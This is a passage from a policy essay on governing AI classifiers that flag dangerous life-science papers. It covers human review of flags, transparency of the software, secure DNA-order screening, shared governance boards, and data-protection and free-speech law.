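If reviewers receive only flagged manuscripts, they will know that the classifier flagged every one, even if the score is hidden. The server therefore needs to mix in unflagged manuscripts, preferably on similar subjects, because reviewers could easily guess that a paper on plant growth was not flagged. A server with five or six flags a week could add the same number of unflagged papers on listed pathogens. This would double the reading, but it would also show how often the classifier misses something.

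A second reader helps further if neither reader knows what the other decided. In the earlier example, a classifier with 99 percent specificity flagged 47 dangerous papers and 527 harmless ones over two years. Suppose each reader wrongly upholds 20 percent of the false flags and correctly upholds 95 percent of the true ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Who decides | Harmless papers upheld, of 527 | Dangerous papers upheld, of 47 |
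|---|---|---|
| One reader | 105 | 45 |
| Two readers, who must both uphold the flag | 21 | 42 |
| Two readers, with a third if they disagree | 55 | 47 |

Requiring two readers to agree protects authors best, but it lets more dangerous papers through. Adding a third reader for split decisions protects authors better than a single reader does and also catches more dangerous papers. Real readers share training and assumptions, so the gains would be smaller than in the table. The gains would mostly disappear if the second reader saw the first one's decision and followed it.

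#### Record the reasons

A reviewer who upholds a flag should write down what harm the text could help cause and which passage creates the risk. Identifying the passage requires the reviewer to at least open the manuscript. Merely repeating the classifier's explanation should not count. In the review of humanities grants, officials copied ChatGPT's reasons into their spreadsheets, and readers could not tell whether a person had considered the project.

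Reviewers should also record their reasons for clearing a flag, though more briefly. These reasons protect a reviewer if a manager later asks why she let a paper through, and they spare the next reviewer from repeating the work. A manager who wants to overrule the reviewer should have to answer her reasons in writing. This requirement might not have stopped NIH's leaders from submitting the full list in 2025, but they would have had to explain what the institute's experts had got wrong about each tuberculosis study.

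#### No penalty before review

An author should not lose a grant, a job or a publication because of a flag that nobody has reviewed. An unreviewed flag can justify a short delay, because nobody can take back a dangerous method once people have copied it, and an experiment may need to stop while someone checks it. The delay should have an end date, when the institution would have to release the work unless a named reviewer had extended the hold and given a reason.

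How long to wait depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. A preprint server that normally takes two days could reasonably take a week to review a flagged manuscript. For a laboratory experiment, the 90 days in the new US policy may be acceptable if the researchers can keep their staff and samples. An open-ended pause puts the whole burden of delay on the researchers and gives the agency little reason to hurry.

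The strongest objection to an end date is that an overworked reviewer might miss the deadline and let something dangerous through. An institution could make an exception for the few cases where an expert has already found a specific danger. In all other cases, a backlog is a sign that the institution needs more reviewers or a narrower criterion.

#### Let the author answer

Before a final decision, the author should see the reasons for the flag and be able to add facts. An abstract may not mention that a virus strain cannot reproduce in people, or that the researchers removed a gene that makes it dangerous. The author can often settle such a question in one email, with much less effort than a panel of experts would need. If the reviewers still object, the author needs the independent appeal described earlier.

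Clearing a flag should also undo its effects. If a preprint server has told other servers or a funder about the flag, it needs to tell them that the flag was wrong, and they need to correct their records. Otherwise the author's next manuscript may get extra scrutiny even after a successful appeal. The server should keep a record of the cleared flag to check its own accuracy, but not use it to judge the author's later work.

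#### Publish how many flags reviewers overturn

Outsiders can tell whether the review is real only if they know how often reviewers overturn flags. In the example above, 92 percent of the flags are false, so careful reviewers would overturn about nine in ten. If the staff of a server with such a classifier reported that reviewers upheld half of the flags, either dangerous papers are much more common than expected or the reviewers agree with the software too readily. The staff could find out which by adding some old, harmless manuscripts with false flags to the pile and counting how many the reviewers upheld.

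Separate figures for each criterion would show which ones are too broad. The server should also publish how long reviews take, how many authors appeal and how many win. Small numbers can identify a laboratory, so the server may need to combine figures from several months or related criteria before publishing them.

US health officials have shown that some of this is possible. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, gives outcomes from an earlier expert review of projects on enhanced pandemic pathogens. The reviewers found the riskiest parts of two proposals unacceptable. The funding institute recommended removing the part on enhanced pathogens from the proposal referred in 2019, and funded no part of the one referred in 2024. The page gives no details of the proposals because the government did not fund the work, but readers can still see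 that review led to different results.

GAO found that the department shares much less about its reviews in general. It tells other parts of the government how many higher-risk projects there are and how it manages their risks, but it doesn't share this more widely. GAO recommended that the department publish key information about the reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. By December 2025, the department had also not acted on GAO's 2023 advice to disclose more about who conducts its reviews of enhanced pandemic pathogens and how they apply the criteria.

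The new national board's annual reports could fill part of this gap, since a finding that a flagged project is not dangerous in effect overturns the flag. But the reports do not have to cover projects that scientists withdrew, or that an agency paused before the board saw them. A report that left these out could show that the board was fair and careful even if most of the lost research never reached it.

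## Open algorithms: what they let others check and what they expose

If reviewers overturn most of a classifier's flags, outsiders will want to know why, and they need to examine the classifier to find out. Sharma and colleagues promise to allow this by keeping their method transparent and their algorithms open source. An open algorithm is a classifier whose code, instructions, criteria and test data are public. Openness helps people find errors, but it also gives the tool to anyone who wants to misuse it, and some of its output could itself be hazardous.

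### The parts that a builder can open

A builder may call a tool open after publishing only some of its parts. Each part lets outsiders check something different:

| Part | What outsiders can check | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Code | How the software selects papers, combines scores and applies the threshold | Whether an institution ran this version |
| Criteria | Whether the definitions are broader than the policy behind them | How the model applies them |
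| Instructions | What the builders told the model to count as evidence | Whether the model follows them |
| Model | Whether the same text gets the same score again | Why it gets that score |
| Labelled data | How often the classifier agrees with experts | Whether the experts were right |
| List of flagged papers | Which fields and topics attract flags | What anyone did with the flags |
| Record of use | Who ran the classifier, with which criterion, and who received the results | Any use that nobody recorded |

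When researchers publish search criteria without the code, readers may not be able to tell which abstracts the search would select. For example, the word list of Sharma and colleagues includes the nerve agent VX. The drug company Vertex gives its experimental drugs names like VX-770, a treatment for cystic fibrosis. Readers can't tell from the list whether the search would select an abstract about that drug, because that depends on how the code decides where a word ends.

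### Errors that readers can find for themselves

Sharma and colleagues printed their word list, an abridged version of their instructions and their main results, so readers can find problems without the team's help. For example, the list treats the names of some whole groups of viruses, such as "Morbillivirus", "Enterovirus" and "Flavivirus", as synonyms for particular controlled agents. Measles is a morbillivirus, polio is an enterovirus and dengue is a flavivirus, so an abstract about any of these diseases passes the first stage if it uses the group's name.

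A more serious problem is the mismatch of names mentioned earlier. The table of definitions and the table of reliability figures both number the nine DURC criteria D1 to D9, but they give clearly different names to seven of them:

| Number | Name in the definitions | Name in the reliability table | Agreement (alpha) for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Enhanced Virulence | Enhanced Harm Potential | 0.797 |
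| D4 | Altered Host Range | Enhanced Transmissibility | 0.752 |
| D5 | Aerosol Transmission | Enhanced Virulence | 0.613 |
| D6 | Altered Tissue Tropism | Immune Evasion | 0.758 |
| D7 | Environmental Persistence | Novel Platform | 0.721 |
| D8 | Weaponisation | Scaled Production | 0.531 |
| D9 | Novel Properties | Weaponization | 0.668 |

The reliability of "Enhanced Virulence" is therefore 0.797 if readers go by its number and 0.613 if they go by its name. Only 0.797 is high enough for tentative conclusions. If the names are right, the table gives no figure for host range or tissue tropism, two of the three criteria that flagged the study of the bat virus BANAL-236. The numbers are probably right, because the printed instructions and the paper's main chart both use the names from the definitions. The names in the reliability table may come from an earlier draft. Anyone with the original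 scores could check whether the numbers or the names are right.

Nobody outside the team could have noticed this if the paper had reported only that eight of the 17 criteria were reliable enough for exploratory work. But because the openness is only partial, readers can see that something is wrong but can't correct it from the paper alone, and they can't rerun the exact instructions from an abridged version.

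### Whether anyone followed the published rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. It gives four reasons. Some details have to stay secret. For example, tax cheats who knew exactly what triggers an audit would avoid those triggers. Software is hard to test unless its designers planned for testing. If a program makes random choices, its operator can pick a convenient result and attribute it to chance. When a system changes often, the published rule may be out of date before anyone has studied it.

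All four apply to research classifiers. For instance, authors can word their papers to avoid a published criterion, and a language model may score the same abstract differently each time. Suppose a paper has a 20 percent chance of a flag on each run. An official who runs the classifier ten times and keeps the worst result has an 89 percent chance of getting a flag (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and can truthfully say that the published classifier produced it.

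Kroll and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a cryptographic commitment. Before it starts screening, a preprint server would put its full instructions, model version, threshold and permitted number of runs into one file, compute a short code from the file, and publish only the code. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing even one word of the file would produce a different code. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the code to confirm that the file hasn't changed since the code was published. If the server has also kept the model's outputs, the auditor can check that each flag followed from the rules in the file.

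This shows that the server applied one rule to everyone, but not that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show whether someone applied a second, private criterion to the same papers, or what a funder or ministry did with the flags afterwards. Publishing ChatGPT's code would not have helped the humanities scholars who lost grants in 2025, because they did not know that officials had used ChatGPT.

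*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) takes the criticism further by listing ten limits of transparency. It argues that people should look across a system instead of inside it, because code has effects only in combination with institutions, habits and people. One limit is that exposure achieves little against someone powerful enough to ignore it. If a virologist shows that a published criterion is too broad, she gains nothing unless the server has to respond. Organizations can also hide important facts by releasing too much information. If a funder published millions of raw scores, few people would learn anything from them.

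Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that no algorithm can be held to account without a critical audience that is interested in it and able to understand it. Danger classifiers have a small audience of this kind because a useful critic needs to know both virology and software. Many such people also depend on the funders and journals that would use the tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* finds that US open-government rules fall short when agencies use algorithms, so critics can't rely on those rules to get the information they need.

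Openness may even make expert judgment worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts under public scrutiny may confine themselves to reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. A biosecurity reviewer whose decisions were all public might uphold a flag because the virus is on a well-known list, even if she knew from experience that the strain was harmless. This risk is a reason to share her detailed explanations with the author and an expert auditor, and to publish only totals.

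These arguments suggest that a record of how the software is used, which builders seldom mention, protects scientists more than open code does. They don't favor secrecy in general, since the mismatched names were found only because the tables were public.

### Open instructions on a closed model

All 232 flags came from GPT-4.1. Outsiders can send text to that model for as long as OpenAI offers it, but they can't inspect it or keep a copy. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat a study that used it. An author who appeals a flag a year later might find that the model that produced it is no longer available.

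The other model that Sharma and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS 120B, doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download it and run the same version indefinitely. But it scored the same papers much lower, so it can't be used to check GPT-4.1's flags. Having a copy of a model would not fully explain its scores either. Kroll and colleagues point out that in machine learning the code shows how a system learned, but the rule it follows comes from the data. A language model's rule is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

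A server could reduce the problem by saving the model's version, its scores and the line of evidence it gave for each score. The server could also use a downloadable model whenever a flag might affect someone. That model may be less capable, and nobody has yet run the tests against expert labels needed to judge whether the loss in accuracy is worth it.

### Licenses that forbid surveillance

Open code also reaches people who want to replace the criterion with their own. Builders can try to prevent this with a license that permits use only on stated conditions. Ordinary open-source licenses put little or no restriction on what people use the software for. Since 2018, some AI developers have added clauses that forbid particular uses. The license for the language model BLOOM, for example, forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Some licenses also require anyone who passes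 the work on to keep the same terms.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven such licenses. Almost all the licenses prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and some clauses deal with military surveillance or biometric identification. The builder of a danger classifier could add a clause that forbids using its scores to rank or punish named scientists.

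These licenses are common but a minority. In January 2024 they covered about 41,700 projects on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, or 24 percent of those with any license. A larger count the next year, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), put the share at 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for open-source licenses. That works out to roughly 79,000 models, nearly twice the earlier number, even though the share had halved.

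Enforcing the clauses is much harder than writing them. The owner first has to discover a violation, and McDuff and colleagues call the tools for this "severely lacking". Software can search public code for copies of a licensed program, but it is less good at showing how people use them. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint forums, and hidden marks that would let developers trace a model or its output. Neither would help much against a ministry, which can run a classifier on its own computers and publish nothing. The scientists it watches may never learn enough to complain. An owner who did find out might still have to sue in the ministry's country.

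A license is weaker still for a tool that consists mainly of instructions. Copyright protects the wording of the 17 definitions but not the idea of scoring abstracts from 0 to 5, so anyone can write new definitions without any legal obligation to the builders.

Forbidding surveillance in the license would also conflict with the promise of open source, because the open-source community holds that users must be free to run a program for any purpose. By that standard, Sharma and colleagues must choose between the two. A restrictive license could still be worth having, because universities, publishers and many funders care about keeping their agreements. Their lawyers would have a reason to refuse if a manager asked for a ranking of scientists. The license would do little to stop a government that already ignores scientists' rights.

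### Publishing the list of flagged papers

A public list of flagged papers would let scientists check the classifier's work and spot unfair patterns. It would also save time for someone looking for dangerous methods. In the earlier example, a person choosing preprints at random would read about 1,000 for each dangerous one, but only six if they chose from the list produced by the two-stage screen.

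A more accurate classifier would put fewer harmless authors on a public list, but it would also make the list more useful to a malicious reader. Without its keyword stage, the same screen would list more than 5,000 harmless papers. Employers, journalists and border officials could find those authors' names with a search engine, and few would know what a flag means.

People who screen for biological hazards disagree about how useful secrecy is. According to the MIT Media Lab, a public database of potential bioweapons can't include newly emerging threats without giving blueprints to people who might use them. But every preprint on a list of flagged papers is already public, and at least one research program maintains a public ranking of viruses by threat. Anyone could also run the open code and recreate the raw list, so withholding the list would only slow them down.

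A list that experts have checked is more sensitive, because nobody can recreate it just by running software and it shows which methods specialists believe would work. Reviewers who uphold a flag need to record the passage that creates the risk, and a list that included those passages would be close to a manual.

Sharma and colleagues name only one flagged paper in the text, but they promise to release their annotated dataset. If the dataset pairs each score with the paper's identifier, anyone can sort it by score and list all 232 flagged papers. A builder who doesn't want to publish that list has to remove the identifiers, but an abstract or a quoted line of evidence would still lead back to the paper.

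### Screening DNA orders without revealing them

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, and cryptography partly solves it. Laboratories order custom DNA for work such as vaccines and cancer treatments, but someone could also order pieces of a dangerous virus, so the companies want to check each order against a list of hazards. Customers want to keep their orders confidential because the sequences may be trade secrets, and the list might help an attacker if it leaked.

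SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation since late 2022, lets a company check an order without showing it to the people who hold the list, and without seeing the list itself. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. **Prepare the list.** Scientists cut the DNA of known hazards into short pieces of 30 or 42 letters, and the matching proteins into pieces of 20 building blocks. For some pieces they add variants that would probably still work. They remove pieces that also occur in harmless genes.
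2. **Scramble the list.** They convert each piece into a hash, a string that looks random. Identical pieces always give identical hashes under the same secret key, but nobody can work back from a hash to the piece. The database server stores only the hashes.
3. **Cut up the order.** The company's software divides the customer's sequence into every possible piece of the same lengths.
4. **Blind each piece.** The software combines each piece with a random number that it keeps to itself, and sends the result to several computers called keyservers.
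5. **Apply the key.** The keyservers apply the secret key to the blinded piece and send it back. They never see the piece itself.
6. **Remove the blinding.** The software takes out its random number, which leaves the hash of the original piece. It has obtained the hash without learning the key.
7. **Compare.** The software sends the hashes to the database server, which looks for exact matches. The server answers "accepted", "alert" or "denied", with a signed and dated statement of which version of the list it used.

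The blinding works because the order of two mathematical operations doesn't matter. In the usual form of this technique, the software turns a piece into a mathematical object *M* and raises it to a random power *r*. The keyservers raise the result to the power of their key *k*:

(*M*ʳ)ᵏ = (*M*ᵏ)ʳ

The software can then undo *r*, leaving *M*ᵏ, the same value that the database holds if the piece is on the list.

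The secret key is essential because, with an ordinary hash, an attacker could hash every piece of every known virus and see which ones appeared on the list. In SecureDNA, the attacker would need the keyservers' help with each guess, and the keyservers limit how many requests they answer. No single keyserver holds the whole key. In one arrangement, five servers each hold a share and any three can do the calculation together, so a thief with two shares learns nothing. The shares also change regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change.

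Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It would have denied about 0.4 percent of the sequences. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so the team counted no random false alarms. Some denied orders were for DNA from relatives of the listed viruses, and many were presumably for legitimate research. For such cases, a laboratory's biosafety officer can issue a digital token that lets the laboratory order the hazards it has permission to study.

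#### What users still have to trust

For *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), outside researchers Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues examined the system mainly through its public code, because the written descriptions were not detailed enough. They found a weakness in how parts of the system confirm each other's identity, and the developers fixed it in version 1.1.0. The weakness existed even though the system's mathematics had already passed a formal proof, which is a good argument for open code.

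But openness does not cover everything. The foundation creates the secret key, issues the master certificates and releases the software, so everyone depends on it. Sherman and colleagues also learned that its defenses rely partly on unpublished monitoring. The code that generates the hazard list is not public either. A curator sees the list in plain form and decides what goes on it. Companies receive only yes-or-no answers, so they would find it hard to tell if the curator had added a harmless gene to obstruct a competitor. At the time of the 2024 paper, every entry was a publicly known hazard, which limited both the damage from a leak and the need for secrecy. The system also can't stop someone from buying a DNA synthesizer for less than $50,000 and using it without screening.

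Secret lists raise the same worry in other fields. In 2021 Apple proposed checking users' photos against a hidden list of child abuse images, and critics warned of risks to privacy and free expression. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) responds to such proposals by describing ways for the public to check a list without seeing it. Independent groups can certify that they approve of the list, and its owner can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it. Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their images. Similar proofs might let a company confirm that its own harmless gene is not on a hazard list. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

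#### Why this would not work for papers

SecureDNA looks for exact matches, and changing a single letter in a piece of DNA produces a completely different hash. The system's builders can allow for this because they can predict many of the changes that leave a dangerous protein working, and add those variants to the list. Nobody could do the same for the sentences that might describe a dangerous experiment. The builders can also search large public databases for pieces that occur in harmless genes, and remove those from the list. But a phrase like "increased transmission" occurs in both dangerous and harmless papers, and telling them apart requires reading the rest of the text.

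The DNA task is also simpler because the system only detects whether an order resembles something on the list, and a biosafety officer decides who may have it. A research classifier has to judge what a paper means and how much it would help someone, which experts dispute. Baum and colleagues expect even DNA matching to become less reliable as software becomes able to design harmful proteins that resemble nothing in nature.

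Preprint servers could still use exact matching for one narrow task, checking new manuscripts for copies of a dangerous protocol that a journal had withheld. The servers would not need to receive the protocol themselves. This check would catch pasted text but miss a rewritten version. SecureDNA's signed statements would be more widely useful. If every flag came with a signed, dated record of the criterion and model behind it, an author could later prove which rule the server had applied.

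### What to publish and what to keep back

A server or funder that adopts a classifier could divide its parts as follows:

| Item | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code, full instructions, criteria and model version | Everyone | Outsiders can find errors such as mismatched names |
| Dated log of changes to the criteria | Everyone | A criterion can't quietly widen under the same name |
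| Number of flags and error rates for each criterion | Everyone | Readers can see which criteria are too broad |
| Test papers that experts judged harmless | Everyone | Other teams can measure false positives |
| Test papers that experts judged dangerous | Auditors | The set would serve as a reading list for an attacker |
| Individual flags, with outputs and reasons | Auditors and the paper's author | The author can answer without public suspicion |
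| Log of who ran the classifier and who received results | Auditors, with totals for everyone | It can expose repurposing, but may name scientists |
| Which unflagged papers experts will read as a check | Nobody in advance | Authors can't prepare for it |
| Flag counts for each scientist or laboratory | Nobody | Their main use is to judge people |
| A permanent, ranked list of confirmed hazards | Nobody | A single leak would do great harm |

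Publishing the full criteria is the most debatable choice, since it helps authors who want to avoid a flag. But virologists can already guess that "H5N1" and "transmission" attract attention, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage honest newcomers. Kroll and colleagues point out that random checks make a system harder to game. Random tax audits, for example, mean that a cheat can't be sure of escaping one. Randomly checking unflagged manuscripts, as suggested earlier, would likewise keep authors from being sure of escaping review.

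Refusing to count flags by laboratory also makes it harder to check whether the classifier treats scientists from some countries more harshly, because an auditor must connect flags with authors to find out. She could do this for a single study, publish the comparison between groups and delete the file that links them. How well this protects the authors depends on whether she deletes the file and on who appoints her.

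Vaccine developers and DNA companies can't prepare for a threat that reviewers keep to themselves, but each needs only part of the information, so reviewers could inform them without keeping a list of confirmed hazards. If a flagged paper describes a dangerous new sequence, the reviewers could tell the health agency responsible for the relevant disease and send the sequence to a DNA screening service, which would block orders for it. SecureDNA's design lets scientists add a sequence without revealing it to the keyservers or the database server.

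## Shared governance and legal limits

A journal that promises to keep flags private can later drop the promise. Sharma and colleagues propose shared governance as the last of four safeguards, so that no group could make such a change alone. Their paper does not explain what each group could decide.

### Five powers to share

Shared governance means that several independent groups, including the scientists affected, control a tool's criteria and uses. Five powers determine who really has control:

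| Power | What someone could do with it alone | One way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Set and change the criterion | Extend a search for dangerous methods to all work on a listed virus | Require a large majority of a board that includes virologists |
| Grant access | Let a ministry run the classifier for its own purposes | Require the consent of both the board and the host |
| See the results | Use flags against authors | Limit them to reviewers, the author and an auditor |
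| Audit | Overlook misuse | Let an outside body choose the auditor |
| Shut the tool down | Keep a harmful screen running, or end a useful one | Let a minority suspend it briefly and a majority end it |

A committee can look inclusive without holding any of these powers. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines governance partly by transparency, accountability and broad participation. An advisory board could draw members from many fields and meet in public, yet have no way to stop the host from sending flags to the police.

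Giving scientists a share of control also creates a conflict of interest, because virologists may want less oversight of virology. That is a good reason to limit how long they can suspend a tool, but a weaker reason to exclude them, since they are most likely to notice when a criterion covers ordinary work.

### How the host changes the risk

A journal or preprint server has the least power over authors, who can usually submit a paper elsewhere. It also needs their manuscripts, which gives it a reason to clear false flags quickly. Its main temptation is to reject harmless papers, because that is easier for an editor than defending a controversial one. Funders can add to the pressure. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 suggests that journals review manuscripts on potentially dangerous research more strictly. It also lists notifying a publisher before submission as one of the safeguards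 a project may need. A journal could therefore learn about a risky project through its funding conditions before the journal's own software screens the manuscript.

A research funder can prevent more harm, since it sees plans before anyone does the experiment, but it can also end a laboratory's work. Under the 2026 policy, most of the five powers belong to parts of one government:

- The White House approved the definition of dangerous research and has final clearance over how agencies apply it.
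- Agencies send scientists' statements about potentially dangerous projects to the White House budget office as well as to the new review board.
- Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can give the board information for its assessments. The policy does not say that the scientist will see it.
- The board and the White House can both audit the statements.

The policy reserves no seat on the board for people chosen by the scientists it affects. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must also report potentially dangerous work that others pay for. A scientist's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages for false statements. These terms add to the pressure on institutions to flag anything doubtful.

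A security agency is the riskiest host for the classifier. It can combine flags with travel records or private messages, and secrecy prevents a flagged scientist from correcting a mistake. Its officials face severe criticism if they miss an attack and almost none if they watch a harmless virologist. But the agency may have information that no journal has, such as evidence that someone is trying to buy a pathogen. This justifies letting an expert reviewer refer a specific, confirmed danger to the agency, which does not need to run the classifier or receive all the flags.

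### The US biosecurity board

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advised on the H5N1 papers, is the closest US model for a governing board. *Title 42, §283r* of the U.S. Code requires the government to have such a board but limits it to providing "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations". *Dual Use Research*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that scientists who ignored the board's advice could still lose federal money.

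The board's charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members from fields such as virology, ethics, law enforcement and scientific publishing. At least eight government departments and offices also send non-voting members. This is a sensible mix for judging dangerous research. But the health secretary appoints the voting members and the chair, and the board cannot meet unless an NIH employee calls or approves the meeting and approves its agenda.

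The NSABB's advice has influenced policy when officials wanted it. In January 2023, for example, the board voted for a new framework for overseeing risky research, as Dev reports in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. The US government included many of the framework's ideas in its 2024 policy, which it replaced two years later.

### The WHO framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different approach in its 2022 framework. Five working groups, with experts from countries including China, India, South Africa and the United States, helped write its values, practical tools and case studies. The framework has separate checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, companies, and civil society and the public. A server or funder could use this list of seven groups to decide who should have a seat on its board.

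WHO's framework is voluntary, and WHO has tested it in Uganda (*Piloting of the global guidance framework*). WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that journals' practices remain inconsistent. Oversight is still overwhelmingly national and fragmented, according to Patnaik's *Beyond Fauci* (2026), and countries negotiating a system for sharing pathogens had not yet agreed on its biosecurity language that November.

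No single government can abolish the WHO's checklists, because any journal can download and adopt them. This makes them more durable than a national board, but nobody has to follow them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

### Boards that officials ignore, replace or dissolve

In July 2014, during a series of safety failures at government laboratories, NIH dismissed 11 of the NSABB's 23 members by email. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that those dismissed included almost everyone with experience of the H5N1 debate. NIH called the change routine rotation and said the members' terms had been renewed several times. Rotation can keep a board from becoming complacent, but replacing so many members at once left the NSABB with little experience of its hardest case.

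Officials can also leave a board idle. NIH lists no NSABB meeting after November 2024 and only five voting members, so three would make a quorum. The board's charter sets a maximum size but no minimum. The version on NIH's website dates from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless renewed, though the site may be out of date. The 2026 policy sends projects to the new review board and does not mention the NSABB. CIDRAP's *Kennedy names 8 new members to preventive services task force* reports that another federal panel, which recommends preventive health services, had not met for more than a year when the health secretary named eight new members.

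Fixed terms offer less protection than they appear to. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve staggered six-year terms so that they don't all leave at once. On April 24, 2026, the White House fired all 22 by email without giving a reason, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The health secretary had earlier dismissed all 17 members of a vaccine advisory committee, a move a federal judge later deemed improper (IBTimes UK's *Trump Axes Entire National Science Board; Democrats Slam 'Stupid' Decision*). The administration has also eliminated 152 advisory committees at science agencies, according to Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board*.

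Some U.S. senators want to create a stronger board by law. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. Officials would find such a body harder to ignore, but its independence might still not be secure. In May 2025, the Supreme Court let the president remove members of two independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, despite laws restricting their removal. A board with the power to block research would also do more damage than an advisory one if a government filled it with loyalists.

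Who can remove a board's members matters more than how long their terms are. If the members come from several organizations, and each organization can replace only its own, no single organization could purge the whole board. Journals can set up such a board by contract. A federal agency would find this much harder, because officials who answer to the president usually have to make the agency's decisions.

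### Data-protection law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, even when it is public. A danger score for a paper with named authors is probably personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data.

Of the regulation's rules, purpose limitation comes closest to a ban on repurposing. An organization must collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and may not then use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect and how the new use could affect them. A journal that tells authors about biosecurity screening could probably screen their manuscripts. But giving the resulting flags to an employer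 for promotion decisions would almost certainly be incompatible, unless the authors consented or a law required it.

The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research and statistics, which it treats as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for if the organization takes precautions, such as removing names where it can. This leaves room for studies of how much hazardous detail the literature contains. The regulation's preamble adds that nobody should use statistical results to support decisions about a particular person, so a ministry could not justify a blacklist as statistics. The preamble contains no equally clear sentence about research.

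A separate rule gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Cancelling a scientist's grant would probably qualify, but delaying a preprint for two days might not. An organization can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person speak to a human and contest the result.

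In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a preprint server might be responsible for an automated decision if a funder relied heavily on its flags, even though the funder formally made the choice.

These protections are weakest when a government hosts the software, which is also the riskiest case. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and a separate EU law covers police work. Governments can also restrict people's rights under the GDPR to protect public security, if a law allows it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

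The United States has no general equivalent, but its Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their free-speech rights. That ban could cover a file of scientists' flagged papers, though it has exceptions for records that a statute authorizes and for authorized law enforcement.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers research screening

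The EU AI Act places most of its duties on systems it lists as high-risk. These include software for hiring, promoting or dismissing workers, assessing students, and deciding who receives essential public benefits. The list does not mention screening papers or research grants, and a grant is unlikely to count as an essential benefit. The duties would therefore not normally apply to a classifier that a journal uses to flag dangerous papers, but they probably would if a university used the same classifier's flags to decide whom to promote.

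The act also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, and systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. It bans some forms of social scoring, in which an organization rates people by their behavior and treats them badly in an unrelated setting. A ministry that restricted scientists' travel because of how often the software had flagged them might break this ban, unless it could rely on the national security exemption.

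### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a private journal from rejecting a paper. It can protect the journal, and sometimes the author, if officials use threats to get a paper rejected. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But in another case that year, over officials' contacts with social media companies, it declined to decide the claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the companies' decisions. An author whose preprint was removed after a call from a government agency would likewise need evidence that the call caused the removal.

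When the government restricts speech based on its content, it must normally show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order that stops publication in advance is even harder to justify. Still, in 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. The order is a weak precedent because no higher court ruled on it. A court might still accept a ban on publishing a detailed protocol for making a pandemic virus, but a flag on an abstract would fall far short of justifying a ban.

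The government has much more freedom when it pays for the work. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" in awarding grants. The court would almost certainly have struck down a law that held all artists to such standards. But it warned that officials may not use subsidies to punish disfavored viewpoints, which was one of the grounds on which the humanities scholars won in 2026. In 2013 the court ruled that the government could not require groups fighting AIDS to adopt its position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because that condition reached beyond the funded program.

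An agency can refuse to fund a scientist's experiment that makes flu spread more easily, but it would have more trouble forbidding that scientist to publish a paper funded by a private foundation. Experiments probably get less legal protection than papers, because the government can regulate dangerous conduct. The U.S. Government describes its 2026 policy as "not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish" research, but a statement of intent gives scientists little to enforce in court.

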